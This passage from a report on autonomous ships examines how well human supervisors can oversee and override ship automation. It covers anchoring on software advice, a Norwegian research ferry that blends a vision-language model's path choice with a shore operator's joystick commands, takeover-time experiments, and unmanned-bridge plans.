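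The Delft and Wuhan software looks for the smallest safe change and adds only a small allowance, so it would recommend a turn not much above 19°. The collision regulations favour turns large enough for the other ship to notice easily. An officer pulled towards the software's figure would therefore make a turn that was harder for the other ship to see and left less room for error in the forecast.

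Aylward and colleagues did not measure anchoring, but two of their observations bear on it. When AIM's suggestions conflicted with participants' plans early in a scenario, participants criticised it strongly and soon stopped treating it as useful. This suggests that they had their own views and were willing to defend them. When AIM's early suggestions matched their plans, however, they seemed more tolerant of later suggestions that did not.

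This tolerance may be reasonable, since advice that has been right several times deserves some credit, and tolerating a suggestion is different from following it. But early agreement in easy traffic is poor evidence that the advice will be good in a difficult encounter. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had also learned to trust an alarm that had worked before, and it did not sound when they needed it.

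The participants' descriptions of AIM as a check on their plans may also understate its influence. With a warning time of 20 minutes or more, a suggestion could appear before a navigator had finished planning. He might then build his plan around the suggestion and later remember it as matching a plan he already had. Interviews after the event cannot easily separate this from real agreement.

A map of dangers should anchor people less than a single recommendation, because it leaves many manoeuvres open, but it can still make their decisions more alike. Itoh and Pedersen report that navigators' results varied less in simulator tests of a display that showed regions of collision danger. This could be an improvement if the navigators had previously disagreed because some misjudged the traffic, but if the display is wrong, everyone may make the same mistake.

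The officer who saw the dim lights of fishing boats missing from her display could use a velocity map to help decide whether slowing down was enough to avoid the ferry. But the map would leave the turn to starboard blank, as if it were safe, because the software had no data on the boats. For technical reasons, the system in the AIM study received other ships' positions only from their own radio transmissions, so it would have missed any boat that did not transmit. The officer can replace the software's manoeuvre or ignore its advice, but neither paper describes a way for her to add her own sightings to the information the software uses.

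Researchers could test for anchoring by having one group of officers enter a plan before seeing the software's suggestion, and another group see the suggestion first. Some of the suggestions would have to be wrong, for instance because a boat was missing from the software's data. If the second group followed the wrong suggestions more often, the advice would be weakening their judgement.

A display on a real bridge could follow the same order. It would show the traffic and the red regions but hide the recommended manoeuvre until the officer had entered one of her own, and then show both. This would take time, so the software would have to show its recommendation at once in an emergency. The head-on encounter, with seven and a half minutes to spare, would give her enough time to enter her own manoeuvre first.

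## A research ferry that blends human and machine commands

When a ferry meets something its software does not recognise, its supervisor on shore may be busy with another vessel. She needs time to understand the situation before she takes over, and the ferry has to do something in the meantime. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested one approach in a Norwegian harbour. After an alert, their software makes a single slow, cautious movement, and a person on shore can take over with a joystick. During the handover, the thrusters receive a blend of the person's command and the software's.

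The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) has been developing the experimental passenger ferry milliAmpère since 2017, according to *Trajectory Planning and Control for Automatic Docking of ASVs with Full-Scale Experiments* (2020). The ferry is 5 metres long, has four swivelling thrusters and normally moves at 2 knots, a slow walking pace.

The system is for hazards that software can locate but not interpret. For example, a blue-and-white flag on a buoy means divers may be in the water nearby. Software that uses only positions and distances, like the velocity map from Delft and Wuhan, would avoid the buoy but could steer the vessel over the divers.

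Christensen and colleagues designed the system around the 2024 draft of the MASS Code, whose rules on the fallback state, the override and changes to the voyage plan are similar to those in the adopted text. Their paper is a preprint that they list as submitted to the journal *Ocean Engineering*.

### From the alert to the joystick

The system relies on a vision-language model, an AI model trained on large numbers of pictures and texts. The model takes a picture and written instructions and answers in words.

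The alert comes from a fast monitor that checks the camera image every second or two. A vision-language model describes the image in one sentence, and another model turns the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The monitor compares this list with the lists for 1,000 ordinary images taken at sea. If even the closest match is too different, the monitor raises an alert.

In a small test, the monitor caught all ten artificial hazards and raised false alarms on about 4% of 100 ordinary pictures. At the monitor's usual speed, that would mean a false alarm every 25 to 50 seconds if each check were independent. Successive pictures look alike, so the false alarms would probably come in clusters, but a supervisor with several ferries could still receive too many to take each one seriously.

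After an alert, a second program marks which parts of the camera picture are water. It generates short, straight paths ahead of the boat and discards any that come within 40 pixels of anything that is not water. Forty pixels represent a shorter distance close to the boat than far away, so the margin is smallest where a collision would happen soonest. The program draws and numbers up to 15 of the remaining paths on the picture. Number 0 means holding position.

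A vision-language model then picks one number and is instructed to prefer 0 if it is uncertain. It also writes three short phrases for the operator on what it sees, why that matters and what the boat should do. The boat follows the chosen path at 1 knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears, and the software does not choose again.

This resembles level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer acts and then informs the human. The designers decided beforehand that every path would be short, straight and slow, but no person checks each path before the boat takes it. The operator's judgement affects the boat's course only when she moves the joystick.

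### Blending the two orders

The thrusters receive a force given by

F = (1 − α)m + (0.5 + 0.5α)h

where m is the software's order, h is the order from the joystick, and α rises from 0 in automatic control to 1 in manual control. In the formula for cars that Wang and colleagues give, the two weights always add up to 1. Here they add up to 1.5 at the start, because the software's order counts in full and the human's counts for half.

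Suppose the software orders 100 newtons ahead and the operator pulls the joystick back to order 100 newtons astern. The figures below are calculated from the formula, not measured on the ferry.

| α | Software's contribution | Operator's contribution | Force on the ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 N ahead | 50 N astern | 50 N ahead |
| 1/3 | 67 N ahead | 67 N astern | None |
| 0.5 | 50 N ahead | 75 N astern | 25 N astern |
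| 1 | None | 100 N astern | 100 N astern |

Once the operator pushes the joystick past a small threshold, α rises steadily and reaches 1 after a set transition time, T. For the first third of T, the thrusters keep pushing the ferry ahead even though the operator has ordered it astern. A ferry moving at a steady speed would still begin to slow at once, because the forward push has halved.

Christensen and colleagues describe the human's authority as immediate and say that the rule guarantees her at least 50%. Her order does take effect immediately, but the 50% is the fraction of her own order that gets through, and at the start the software's order has twice the weight of hers. Early in the transition, her order can weaken the software's but cannot reverse it, which makes it closer to advice than to a command. In one respect it is weaker than advice, because the software does not re-evaluate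 its chosen path when she opposes it.

How much this matters depends on T, and Christensen and colleagues do not state its length. If T is one second, the operator may not notice the delay. If it is ten seconds, a ferry moving at 1 knot could travel up to 5 metres, its own length, before she has full control. But a gradual transition avoids a sudden lurch, which matters on a boat with standing passengers. The MASS Code requires an override to take effect immediately, but that requirement leaves unclear whether it is enough to apply only part of the operator's command at first.

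The delay matters most when the two orders are directly opposed. If the operator pushes the ferry sideways while the software is driving it ahead, no sideways order cancels hers, and half her push takes effect immediately. If she and the software both order 100 newtons ahead, the thrusters briefly receive an order for 150.

The software's order may also grow while she resists it. A program that keeps a boat on a path usually pushes harder when something slows or deflects the boat, as the autopilot at Nagoya did. If the software raised its order to 200 newtons, the two orders would cancel at α = 0.6 instead of 1/3. But at α = 1 the software's order has no weight, whatever its size, so the operator always prevails in the end, unlike the pilot at Nagoya.

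Remote driving can instead give the controller priority over the driver. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes shared control in which the controller checks whether a driver's command is safe, carries it out if it passes, and otherwise overrides the driver to prevent a collision. The ferry's blending rule has no such check, so it would let an operator drive the boat into a quay.

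#### Letting go of the joystick

After the operator releases the joystick, manual control lasts for another period of T. α then falls back to 0 over a further T, returning control to the software without her confirmation. An operator who lets go to study the screen, or because she wants the boat to drift, may find that it has resumed the path she interrupted.

Christensen and colleagues chose this arrangement partly to handle a radio link that drops during a handover. When the joystick commands stop arriving, the ferry returns to automatic control instead of acting on partial commands from both the operator and the software. This is sensible if the operator took over only to bring the ferry home. But if she took over because the path was dangerous, the software resumes control and is still set to follow that path. The rule does not distinguish between these cases. Holding position after an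 interrupted takeover would give more weight to her judgement, at least where doing so is safe.

A push too light to cross the threshold leaves α at 0 but still adds half its force, so the operator can nudge the ferry without taking over. The software would probably correct for the nudge.

### How well the model recognised hazards

Christensen and colleagues tested the model's part of the chain on 40 harbour scenes from the ferry's camera, ten for each of four hazards. The diver flags and the people in the water were real, but the researchers used an image generator to add fires and warning signs to ordinary pictures. They ran ten vision-language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, some at several settings, making 21 combinations of model and setting.

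In the first experiment, the models described each scene and received a score from 0 to 1. Half of the score was for identifying the hazard, a quarter for explaining why it mattered and a quarter for proposing a sensible action. OpenAI's GPT-5 at its highest setting scored 0.87 but took 59 seconds on average. GPT-4.1, an older model, did nearly as well, scoring 0.83 in just under six seconds.

GPT-5 also marked the answers, comparing each with one written by people. It was not told which company's model it was marking, but it may have given higher marks to wording like its own. This makes the lead of OpenAI's models over the others less certain.

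Nearly every model recognised the fires. The diver flag was much harder, with a best score of 0.62, and models often mistook a flag or a distant swimmer for a buoy or clutter. Some models still recommended slowing down or keeping clear without identifying the hazard. An operator who reads such advice may assume the software has detected the divers and not look for them herself.

### How well it chose a path

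The second experiment compared the models' choices with those of people. At least 11 people looked at each scene, marked every path they found acceptable and picked the best one. A path counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them had marked it, and up to three paths could count as best if people disagreed. The researchers also tried simple rules that ignored what the picture meant.

| Method | Acceptable choice | Best choice |
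|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at a low setting, majority of three answers | 27 of 40 scenes | 19 of 40 scenes |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 20 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Always hold position | 18 of 40 | 15 of 40 |

GPT-5's lead in this sample is small, and the margins of error overlap. It was also the best of 21 combinations on these same scenes, so part of its lead may be luck. It took about 16 seconds to answer. The table's results use the majority of three answers, whereas the ferry acts on a single answer.

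A good description did not guarantee a good choice. Five combinations, including GPT-4.1, had exactly the same totals as the rule of always holding position, probably because they nearly always did so. For the diver flags, GPT-5 chose an acceptable path in six scenes out of ten. Always going to starboard was acceptable in seven, though never the best choice.

The people who judged the paths saw the same single picture and numbered options as the models. Their agreement is evidence that a choice looks reasonable from that picture, but it does not establish that the choice is safe, because the path may lead towards something outside the frame.

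The third experiment used the ten fire scenes and measured distance from the fire instead of opinion. The researchers simulated the ferry moving at 1 knot for a minute along the path GPT-5 had chosen. It ended up on average 3.5 metres further from the fire, while keeping its course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer and turning to starboard 2.9 metres closer. The results for GPT-5's paths ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away. Without the best scene, the average gain would be about 1.7 metres.

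Ten seconds into the simulation, the ferry was on average slightly closer to the fire. All the paths lead forward from the bow, so the software can steer around a fire or stop short of it but cannot back away. An operator can back the ferry away using a joystick.

### When the model does not answer

The ferry holds position and notifies the operator if the model takes too long, returns an error or gives an answer in the wrong form, or if the second program finds no safe path. In the experiments that used three answers, the ferry also held position when all three differed.

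Holding position is a natural default for a slow boat in a sheltered harbour, and it gives the operator time to think. Its safety depends on the hazard. The people who judged the scenes found it acceptable in seven of the ten scenes with signs, six with fires and four with a person in the water, but in only one with a diver flag. They may have disliked a boat running its thrusters above divers to stay in place.

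Holding position by default therefore works least well in the situations the models handle worst. A model that cannot interpret a diver flag may hold position because its instructions favour that when it is uncertain, and a connection error has the same result. In both cases, the ferry waits near the divers for a human to notice them.

The models ran on their providers' computers, so the ferry could lose them in a network failure. If the same failure cut the link to shore, the ferry would have neither a model to choose a path nor an operator to override it. Christensen and colleagues suggest using smaller models that could run on the boat or at the operator's workstation. A model on the boat would keep working without the network, but it might recognise less. The smallest models in their tests, the GPT-5 nano versions, scored between 0.36 and 0.59 for describing the scenes.

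### Five runs in the harbour

In the fourth experiment, the researchers ran the whole chain on the water five times, with a diver flag on a blue buoy. They triggered the alert by hand, so the runs did not test the monitor. GPT-5, at a medium setting, chose the path. In one run, it correctly described the flag on the starboard side, warned that divers might be nearby and chose a path down the middle of the channel. A person on shore then took over and drove the ferry to a dock.

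The model took about 30 seconds to respond. The researchers' method assumes that the boat starts from rest. A ferry that kept moving at its normal 2 knots during those 30 seconds would travel about 31 metres, possibly past the flag. The researchers recommend using a model that responds in under ten seconds and checks the scene repeatedly, followed by a slower model if there is time.

The same five runs also served as a small study of the handover. Two of the five participants had driven a boat before, but none had driven one remotely. The researchers asked each to imagine being the captain in charge of ten ferries, and brought them to the controls after the software had begun its manoeuvre. All five took over without a collision and reached the nearest dock.

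Several participants did not fully understand whether the software was steering or only making a suggestion, or when it had tried to steer away from the flag. Some were unsure when the alert had begun, although the map showed it. They looked at either the camera pictures or the map and missed what was on the other. They also found the model's explanation too long to read while trying to act, and wanted the ferry's predicted path drawn on the camera picture.

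NTNU researchers developed the workstation through seven rounds of design, according to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design*. The extra screens for the alert were newer and unfinished, which probably added to the confusion. Even so, participants who did not know whether the software was steering failed the first part of the four-part test. They passed the third part because the joystick worked.

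Blending makes this kind of confusion more serious. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021), a paper on drones, notes that when human and machine commands mix, the human must know how their shares are changing. An operator who feels the ferry respond weakly might think the joystick is faulty when in fact α has not risen yet. Displaying the current shares, or at least which side has the larger one, would help her tell the difference. Christensen and colleagues recommend always keeping the mode visible and announcing every change.

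The study could not test whether people use the override wisely. The researchers had told participants they would need to take control, so nobody had to decide whether the software's choice was good enough to leave alone. A harder test would mix good and bad paths and let participants decide when to intervene.

### Advising the model in words

The descriptions of the two collision-avoidance aids, one from Delft and Wuhan and the other from Wärtsilä, include no way for an officer to report something the software had missed. A vision-language model makes this easier in principle, because it accepts text along with a picture. An operator could advise the model by typing or saying, for example, that divers had left the dock ten minutes earlier, and the model could take that into account when it chose a path.

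Christensen and colleagues did not try this. Their model received only the picture and fixed instructions, and it chose once. They cite their earlier work in which an operator plans a boat's mission in conversation with a language model and remains the master. A similar exchange during an alert would need a fast model and an operator who was already paying attention, and the researchers would have to check that the model weighted the report properly.

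### What would change on a larger ship

The ferry's small size and low speed make several problems easier. It can hold position with its thrusters, and at 1 knot an operator has some time to correct a poor choice. A loaded cargo ship may need a long distance to stop and usually cannot hold position in a crosswind, so its designers would need another default. A large ship may also be unable to follow a short, straight path that is safe for a 5-metre boat.

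The tests gave the model one forward-facing image and did not cover darkness, rain or glare, so they do not show how the system would perform at night, when the officer noticed the dim lights. Radar could help the system judge distances and detect objects outside the image, though it could not identify a flag. The models date from 2025, and later ones may recognise the flag more often or answer faster, but the blending rule would stay the same.

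## Experiments on how well people take over an automatic ship

An override is useful only if there is time to use it. The time budget is the time between the alert and the ship's last effective manoeuvre, in which a supervisor has to notice the warning, understand the traffic, decide what to do and take control. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* argues that an override button gives only the appearance of control if operators lack the information, understanding or opportunity to act. A short time budget takes away the opportunity and often the understanding too.

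Suppose a ship under automatic control meets another head-on, each at 12 knots, so that the gap closes at 24 knots. The software alerts a supervisor on shore when the ships are 3 nautical miles apart. The latest she can usefully turn is at 1 mile, when the ship has to turn 60° to pass half a mile clear. The gap takes 5 minutes to close from 3 miles to 1, so if she needs 2 minutes to take over, she has 3 minutes to spare.

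Suppose she supervises three such ships, and each meets a different vessel at the same moment. She deals with them one after another. The turns below are calculated as in the earlier head-on example, where a ship turns instantly and the other vessel does nothing.

| Ship | She has control after | Gap by then | Turn needed to pass half a mile clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 seconds | 2.2 miles | 26° |
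| Second | 240 seconds | 1.4 miles | 42° |
| Third | 360 seconds | 0.6 miles | 113° |

She reaches the third ship a minute too late. A real ship, which takes time to turn, would probably not get clear.

If she needed only 100 seconds for each ship, all three takeovers would just fit. An alert at 3.4 miles would also give her enough time, but the further ahead the software has to predict, the more false alarms it will raise and the more real dangers it will miss. If the supervised ship slowed to 6 knots at the alert, the gap would close more slowly, but the 60° turn would have to start earlier, at about 1.5 miles, leaving her about 295 seconds, slightly less than before. It would help more if the software started a modest turn while she worked out what was happening, provided it turned the right way.

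All this assumes that the software detects when it needs help. If it doesn't, the time budget starts when she notices the problem herself. Noticing it at 1.5 miles would leave her 75 seconds.

### How long masters take to reach the bridge

The 120 seconds in the example is an assumption, and takeover times depend heavily on how takeover is defined. In a driving-simulator experiment with 60 people aged 20 to 76, 90% of the heavily distracted drivers looked back at the road within about 4 seconds of a request to take over, and switched off the automation within about 8. These figures show how soon the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but not how soon they understood the traffic around them.

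*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that estimate a person already in the control room needs around 20 seconds or more to take over safely. To study takeovers on merchant ships, the researchers asked 47 master mariners, who are licensed to command a ship, about occasions when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. For a master who was asleep in a cabin, this is much like taking over from an automatic ship, because the master must take charge of a situation that may be urgent without having seen it develop.

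The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine cases, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide. They recalled taking 3.2 of the 10.3 minutes available in their most recent emergency call, and 3.1 of the 8.1 minutes available in their most stressful one. On these averages, a master could have dealt with two of the most stressful calls in a row in the time available, but not three.

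Some estimates were much longer than the averages. Nine of the 47 participants said they needed five minutes in an emergency, during which a ship at 18 knots travels 1.5 nautical miles. The longest estimate was ten minutes, which exceeds the average time budget in the most stressful cases. The estimates had almost no correlation with experience (−0.007).

Collision avoidance was the most common reason for the calls that masters found most stressful, even though they deal with such encounters throughout their careers. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that the officers may have called too late. Software could also call too late if it tried to resolve an encounter by itself for as long as possible and alerted a human only when that failed.

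In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms effective. A master can ask an officer what the other ship has been doing for the past ten minutes. On a ship with nobody on the bridge, the master would have only the alarms and displays.

The respondents gave these estimates from memory, in some cases probably years later, and they were volunteers recruited through shipping companies and seafarers' associations. The estimates also include the walk to the bridge. An operator already at a console in a remote operations centre would save that time, though she might lose some of it if she had been attending to another ship.

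On a river, even a short walk to the wheelhouse may take too long. A barge at 8 knots travels about 740 metres in three minutes, so if the boatmaster took as long as the merchant masters to get there, the barge could already be aground. *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing* (Schipper and Hijdra, 2025) analyses the risks of steering Dutch inland vessels from shore. Its 11 main risks include a failed changeover of control between the wheelhouse and the shore, and inadequate briefing of the person taking over. Schipper and Hijdra conclude that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse until the vessel has a reliable fallback for a lost data link, such as an automatic mode that can hold a safe position or track.

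Schipper and Hijdra's work is a risk analysis, not an experiment. It assumes that operators are not tired and have no competing tasks, which are the conditions under which a takeover is most likely to succeed.

### Twenty seconds, sixty seconds and three vessels

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 navigators and gamers in a simulator. Each participant watched for 5 or 30 minutes, supervised one vessel or three, and had 20 or 60 seconds to act once the situation became critical. Some had a decision support system. Everyone faced one event in which the automation detected the danger and handed over control, and another in which they had to detect the danger themselves and take over.

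Participants performed worse with three vessels than with one, worse with 20 seconds than with 60, and worse without decision support. Watching for longer affected their boredom but had only minor effects on their performance. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall.

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) ranks the factors that affected how well people took over. Its data came from 16 experienced navigators and 16 gamers who supervised a simulation of milliAmpere2, a passenger ferry that NTNU designed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. Available time had the largest effect, followed by task complexity and whether the participant received a warning. Boredom mattered only in combination with available time, and experience had no significant effect. The two papers appear to describe the same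 experiment, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Cheng and colleagues also built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from conditions such as available time to measures of performance, and from those to errors. They estimated the probabilities by counting trials. If one of four people facing the same combination of conditions failed, the estimated chance of failure would be 25%, and a second failure among the four would double it. Five conditions with two settings each can combine in 32 ways, and the study had 32 participants. The network is therefore more useful for showing which conditions matter than for predicting how often an operator will fail.

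#### Navigators and gamers

The result for navigators and gamers is not settled, because the preprint and the published version differ. In the preprint, which has the same title, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that skill influenced performance in combination with the number of vessels and decision support, and that the gamers did better. In the published version, neither group did better than the other.

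Neither version shows that a remote operator needs no seamanship. Participants had to react within a minute for a small ferry in a canal, and people who play video games have practice in reading screens quickly. An officer on a cargo ship may have ten minutes to interpret the collision regulations and guess what a fishing boat will do next. Navigators might do much better than gamers at that task.

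The short time windows also suit a small ferry better than a large ship. In the head-on example, an alert 60 seconds before the last useful turn would come at 1.4 miles. A supervisor who needed 120 seconds to take control would have it at 0.6 miles, as late as she was for the third ship.

Warnings matter partly because people are poor at finding faults in automation unaided, which they must do to take over without a warning. In two studies, with 50 and 60 participants, seafarers had difficulty recognising and diagnosing such faults.

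#### How many ships one person can supervise

Man and Persson, who studied future remote centres for electric vehicle ferries, note that operators may have to supervise several vessels at once. Munin, an early project on uncrewed ships, envisaged six per operator.

Suppose each of six ships calls for help once during an eight-hour watch, at a random moment, and each takeover needs two minutes. In about one watch in eight, at least two calls would come within two minutes of each other. This might be acceptable if most calls left ten minutes to act. But real calls would not be independent. Ships in the same area can enter the same fog bank, and ships with the same software can misread the same kind of buoy, so several calls are most likely to come together when each is difficult.

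The simulator results suggest that extra ships cause trouble even without such a queue, since participants with three vessels did worse although each person had only two events to deal with. This result is for three vessels only. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a student thesis, notes how little research there is on how many ships a person can monitor. It divided 13 participants into groups with one, three or six vessels, but groups of four or five people are too small to establish a limit.

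### Intervening when, and only when, necessary

Most takeover studies measure how quickly people act and whether they avoid the immediate danger. Norwegian researchers also included encounters in which the right response was to leave the software in control.

Seven second-year deck officers each supervised an 80-metre container ship through the same eight encounters in a full-scale bridge simulator, in random order, for 56 runs in all. The encounters came from real traffic at a ferry crossing in Storfjorden, a fjord three to four miles wide in north-western Norway. Each run began with a notification that the ship was entering a difficult situation, and the officer then came onto the bridge. A chart showed the original route and the software's planned deviation from it, which would begin one to two minutes after the notification. The officer could take over or leave the software in control.

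The researchers wrote the manoeuvres beforehand and made some of them dangerous or poor. Independent experts judged which encounters needed an intervention, and the method excludes those on which the experts disagree. This makes the scoring clear but removes the ambiguous encounters, where human judgement may be worth most.

The researchers calculated two scores:

sensitivity = timely interventions ÷ runs that needed one

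specificity = runs rightly left alone ÷ runs that needed no intervention

A good supervisor needs both high sensitivity and high specificity. An officer who always takes over has a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of 0, and one who never takes over has the reverse.

The totals imply that four of the eight encounters needed an intervention. There were as many needless interventions as missed or late ones, so the officers took over about as often as they should have, but partly in the wrong encounters. One officer intervened in seven encounters, catching all four bad manoeuvres but also replacing three good ones, for a specificity of 0.25. Another intervened only twice and so missed at least two bad manoeuvres.

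Results varied as much between encounters as between officers. In one encounter, all seven officers rightly took over. In another, five of the seven took over although the experts thought it unnecessary. The traffic in that encounter was hard to read because a ferry gave way to a large cruise ship when the regulations required the ferry to keep its course. Overall, the officers supervised well in simple encounters and less well in complex ones.

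These numbers are small, and the officers were new to the system. The eight encounters were much harder than most situations on a voyage. But the officers were trained, awake, supervising only one ship and expecting trouble, and they still made both kinds of mistake.

#### When taking over creates the danger

Two of the five needless interventions in the cruise-ship encounter brought the ships dangerously close together. When interviewed afterwards, those officers were unaware of this and thought they had understood the situation and acted well. In the *Crown Princess* accident, an officer similarly took the wheel to correct a turn and made it worse.

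Needless interventions matter more as software improves. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 manoeuvres, of which ten are dangerous, and a supervisor correctly judges 80% of the dangerous ones and 80% of the safe ones. She stops eight dangerous manoeuvres and misses two, but she also replaces 198 of the 990 safe ones. If every dangerous manoeuvre would have led to an accident, her interventions prevent more accidents than they cause only if fewer than about one in 25 of those 198 replacements causes an accident. If only one manoeuvre in 1,000 is dangerous, the limit falls to about one in 250.

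These figures are invented, and a real supervisor would adapt. After watching hundreds of good manoeuvres, she would probably intervene less, so she would make fewer needless interventions but be more likely to miss the bad manoeuvre. Most needless interventions are harmless, because they replace one safe turn with another. Even so, a centre that counts only missed interventions will encourage its operators to intervene too often.

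Several officers who took over needlessly explained that they had wanted to make the manoeuvre at once instead of waiting for the software to begin, so they were not disagreeing with the planned manoeuvre. Turning early is good seamanship when a ship has to give way, because it shows the other vessel what to expect. The researchers suggest letting the operator approve a manoeuvre so that the software can start it immediately. An approval button would remove this reason for taking over and let later experiments distinguish impatience from mistrust.

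When operators do disagree with the software, it could check what they choose to do instead. An alarm like the one in the Delft and Wuhan design might have warned the two officers who did not realise how close they were bringing the ships. The alarm would depend on a correct forecast, so an officer should be able to keep to her decision if she has seen something the software has not detected.

The fastest officer in the experiment took control 15 seconds after the notification. This was a good result only if 15 seconds was enough to understand the traffic, even though it would rate as excellent in a study of takeover times. The officer had at least a minute before the ship turned, so there was little reason to hurry the decision.

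### Showing supervisors the software's reasoning

The officers at Storfjorden saw only the planned route, not the reasons for it, which van de Merwe and colleagues count as part of transparency. In a simple crossing, the route is nearly enough because officers can infer the reasons from it. If a ship approaches from starboard and the software plans a turn to pass behind it, the officer can tell that the software has detected the ship and planned the turn because its own ship must give way.

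When several ships are nearby, the same line on the chart can have more than one explanation. The software may plan to hold course because it predicts that the other ship will give way, or because it has not detected that ship. The officers tended to take over when the software's decision was hard to explain, which suggests that a clearer display would prevent some needless interventions.

After the runs, the officers also rated how well they had understood the reasons for the software's proposals. Those who reported a better understanding did not make more accurate decisions, and they did not clearly intervene less. Seven people are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result fits the cruise-ship encounter, where officers who had misread the traffic were confident they had read it correctly. How well operators think they have understood is therefore a poor test of a display.

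The researchers propose a better experiment, in which operators would face the same encounters with two versions of the chart. One version would also mark the ships that the software has taken into account, and in some encounters the software would fail to detect one of the ships. Comparing operators' accuracy with the two versions would show whether the marks help. Another version could show the software's prediction of the traffic in fast-forward.

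Marking the detected ships on the chart seems particularly promising because it gives the supervisor something specific to check. The officer who saw dim lights through the window could see at once that the chart had no marks in that direction. A written explanation of a turn to avoid the ferry might be accurate and persuasive but not mention the fishing boats.

Explanations also take time to read, as participants who took over the NTNU ferry found. If an explanation added 30 seconds to each takeover in the head-on example, the supervisor would reach the second ship at the last useful moment and the third at the moment of collision. If the supervisor had only one ship and five minutes, the same explanation would be worth reading. Experiments on transparency therefore need to measure decision time along with awareness and workload, and to vary the number of ships.

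Decision support helped participants in Veitch and colleagues' experiment even though they had a minute or less, so extra information does not always take more time than it saves. But support that tells an operator what to do does not give her a better basis for refusing. For that, she needs a display that helps her judge whether the software is right.

### What simulators leave out

The longest watch in these experiments lasted 30 minutes, about when Bainbridge expected attention to start failing. A supervisor on an ocean route may watch for months without a serious event, so we can infer little about such a supervisor from the finding that boredom had only minor effects.

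People in a simulator also know that something will happen, because they are there to be tested. At Storfjorden, each notification came at the start of a test that required a decision. In an operations centre, if the first 39 alerts of the week needed no action, a supervisor may respond to the fortieth just as quickly but look less carefully.

Simulators can also underestimate how well people would take over. The Storfjorden officers had no time to learn how the software behaved, and after a year of working with it they might have known which manoeuvres to distrust. A real supervisor would also know her ship and her route. However, she would rarely practise steering by hand. If she worked on shore, she would also lack the physical cues available on board and depend more on technology as a result, as Lynch points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*.

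Laboratories are unlikely to run a watch lasting several months, but an operations centre could collect the evidence during normal work. It could record how long each operator took to respond to each alert, what she did, and whether experts later agreed with her decision. It could also insert simulated encounters into quiet watches without telling her when to expect them, as long as a colleague looked after the real ships. These records would also include successful takeovers, which never appear in accident reports.

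### Whether operators can always be ready

The experiments support the claim that an alert operator with one ship, a clear warning and enough time can usually take over and act sensibly in simple traffic. They do not support the MASS Code's stronger expectation that operators always be able and prepared to take over without risk to the outcome of the task.

The word "always" makes the Code's clause on readiness hard to satisfy. Training can shorten a takeover, but an operator who needs two minutes per ship cannot take over three ships, one after another, within five minutes. Speed is not enough either, since the officers at Storfjorden were ready to take over and sometimes did so when they should not have.

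The clause makes more sense as a demand on the people who design and staff the system. For each kind of alert, a company could state how much warning the operator will receive and test its operators with that much warning, counting needless interventions as well as missed ones. The slowest operators matter more than the average. A centre that allowed three minutes because that is about the average masters need would give too little time to the nine who said they needed five. If the warning is too short for nearly all operators, the company has to give each operator fewer ships, keep a qualified person on the bridge, or show that the software can handle that situation without help.

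## Ships now sailing under automatic navigation

In Japan, a ferry and three cargo ships run commercial services with a crew on board and software that can steer. Polaris Shipping, a South Korean company, hopes to leave the bridge of an ore carrier empty on the open ocean and call an officer when the ship needs one, but it first has to find out how quickly its crews respond. The US Navy has tested fast boats with nobody aboard, and two of its tests in 2025 ended in accidents.

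### An officer on call

The Polaris project is still a study. The classification society ABS, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them, announced in June 2026 that it would examine leaving the bridge empty for part of a voyage (ABS, 2026). Its partners are Polaris, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the navigation-software company Avikus. Officers would leave the bridge only in defined low-risk conditions, such as an ocean passage, and would return for the rest of the voyage.

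Avikus already sells HiNAS Control. *Avikus maritime self-piloting internationally certified* (Payne, 2026) reports that the system detects other vessels, manoeuvres to avoid them based on the collision regulations, and has type approval from the Norwegian classification society DNV. But The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes the approved product as a navigation support system, so the approval does not settle whether a ship may sail with nobody on the bridge. ABS will compare the unmanned-bridge concept with existing rules and list the gaps, but a flag state would still have to approve a real ship.

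ABS does not explain in its announcement what would trigger the call to the officer, how it would reach her or how she would take control. Polaris plans to use its own operating data, including crew response times, to set the boundary between human and automatic operation.

The ship could call her when conditions change, for example when fog closes in or another vessel comes within ten miles. Or it could wait until the software cannot resolve an encounter, which might leave her less than the roughly three minutes that masters told Wróbel and colleagues they needed in an emergency.

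If the sensors miss a small boat, the software will not call the officer under either arrangement. An officer on watch might still see the boat's light, but one in her cabin judges only the situations the software calls her for, like the passive operator Zhang and colleagues describe. She has no independent view until she reaches the bridge, so she fails the fourth part of the test even if the override works perfectly.

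There is little research on leaving a ship's bridge unmanned for parts of a voyage. *Sailing into the future with periodically unmanned bridges*, a simulator study with eight experienced navigators, is by its own account one of the first empirical evaluations. It gives open sea, clear weather and no technical defects as examples of suitable conditions, and suggests that the practice might help with crew shortages and fatigue. An officer who sleeps until needed may at least be more alert than one at the end of a long watch.

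### Japan's ferry and cargo ships

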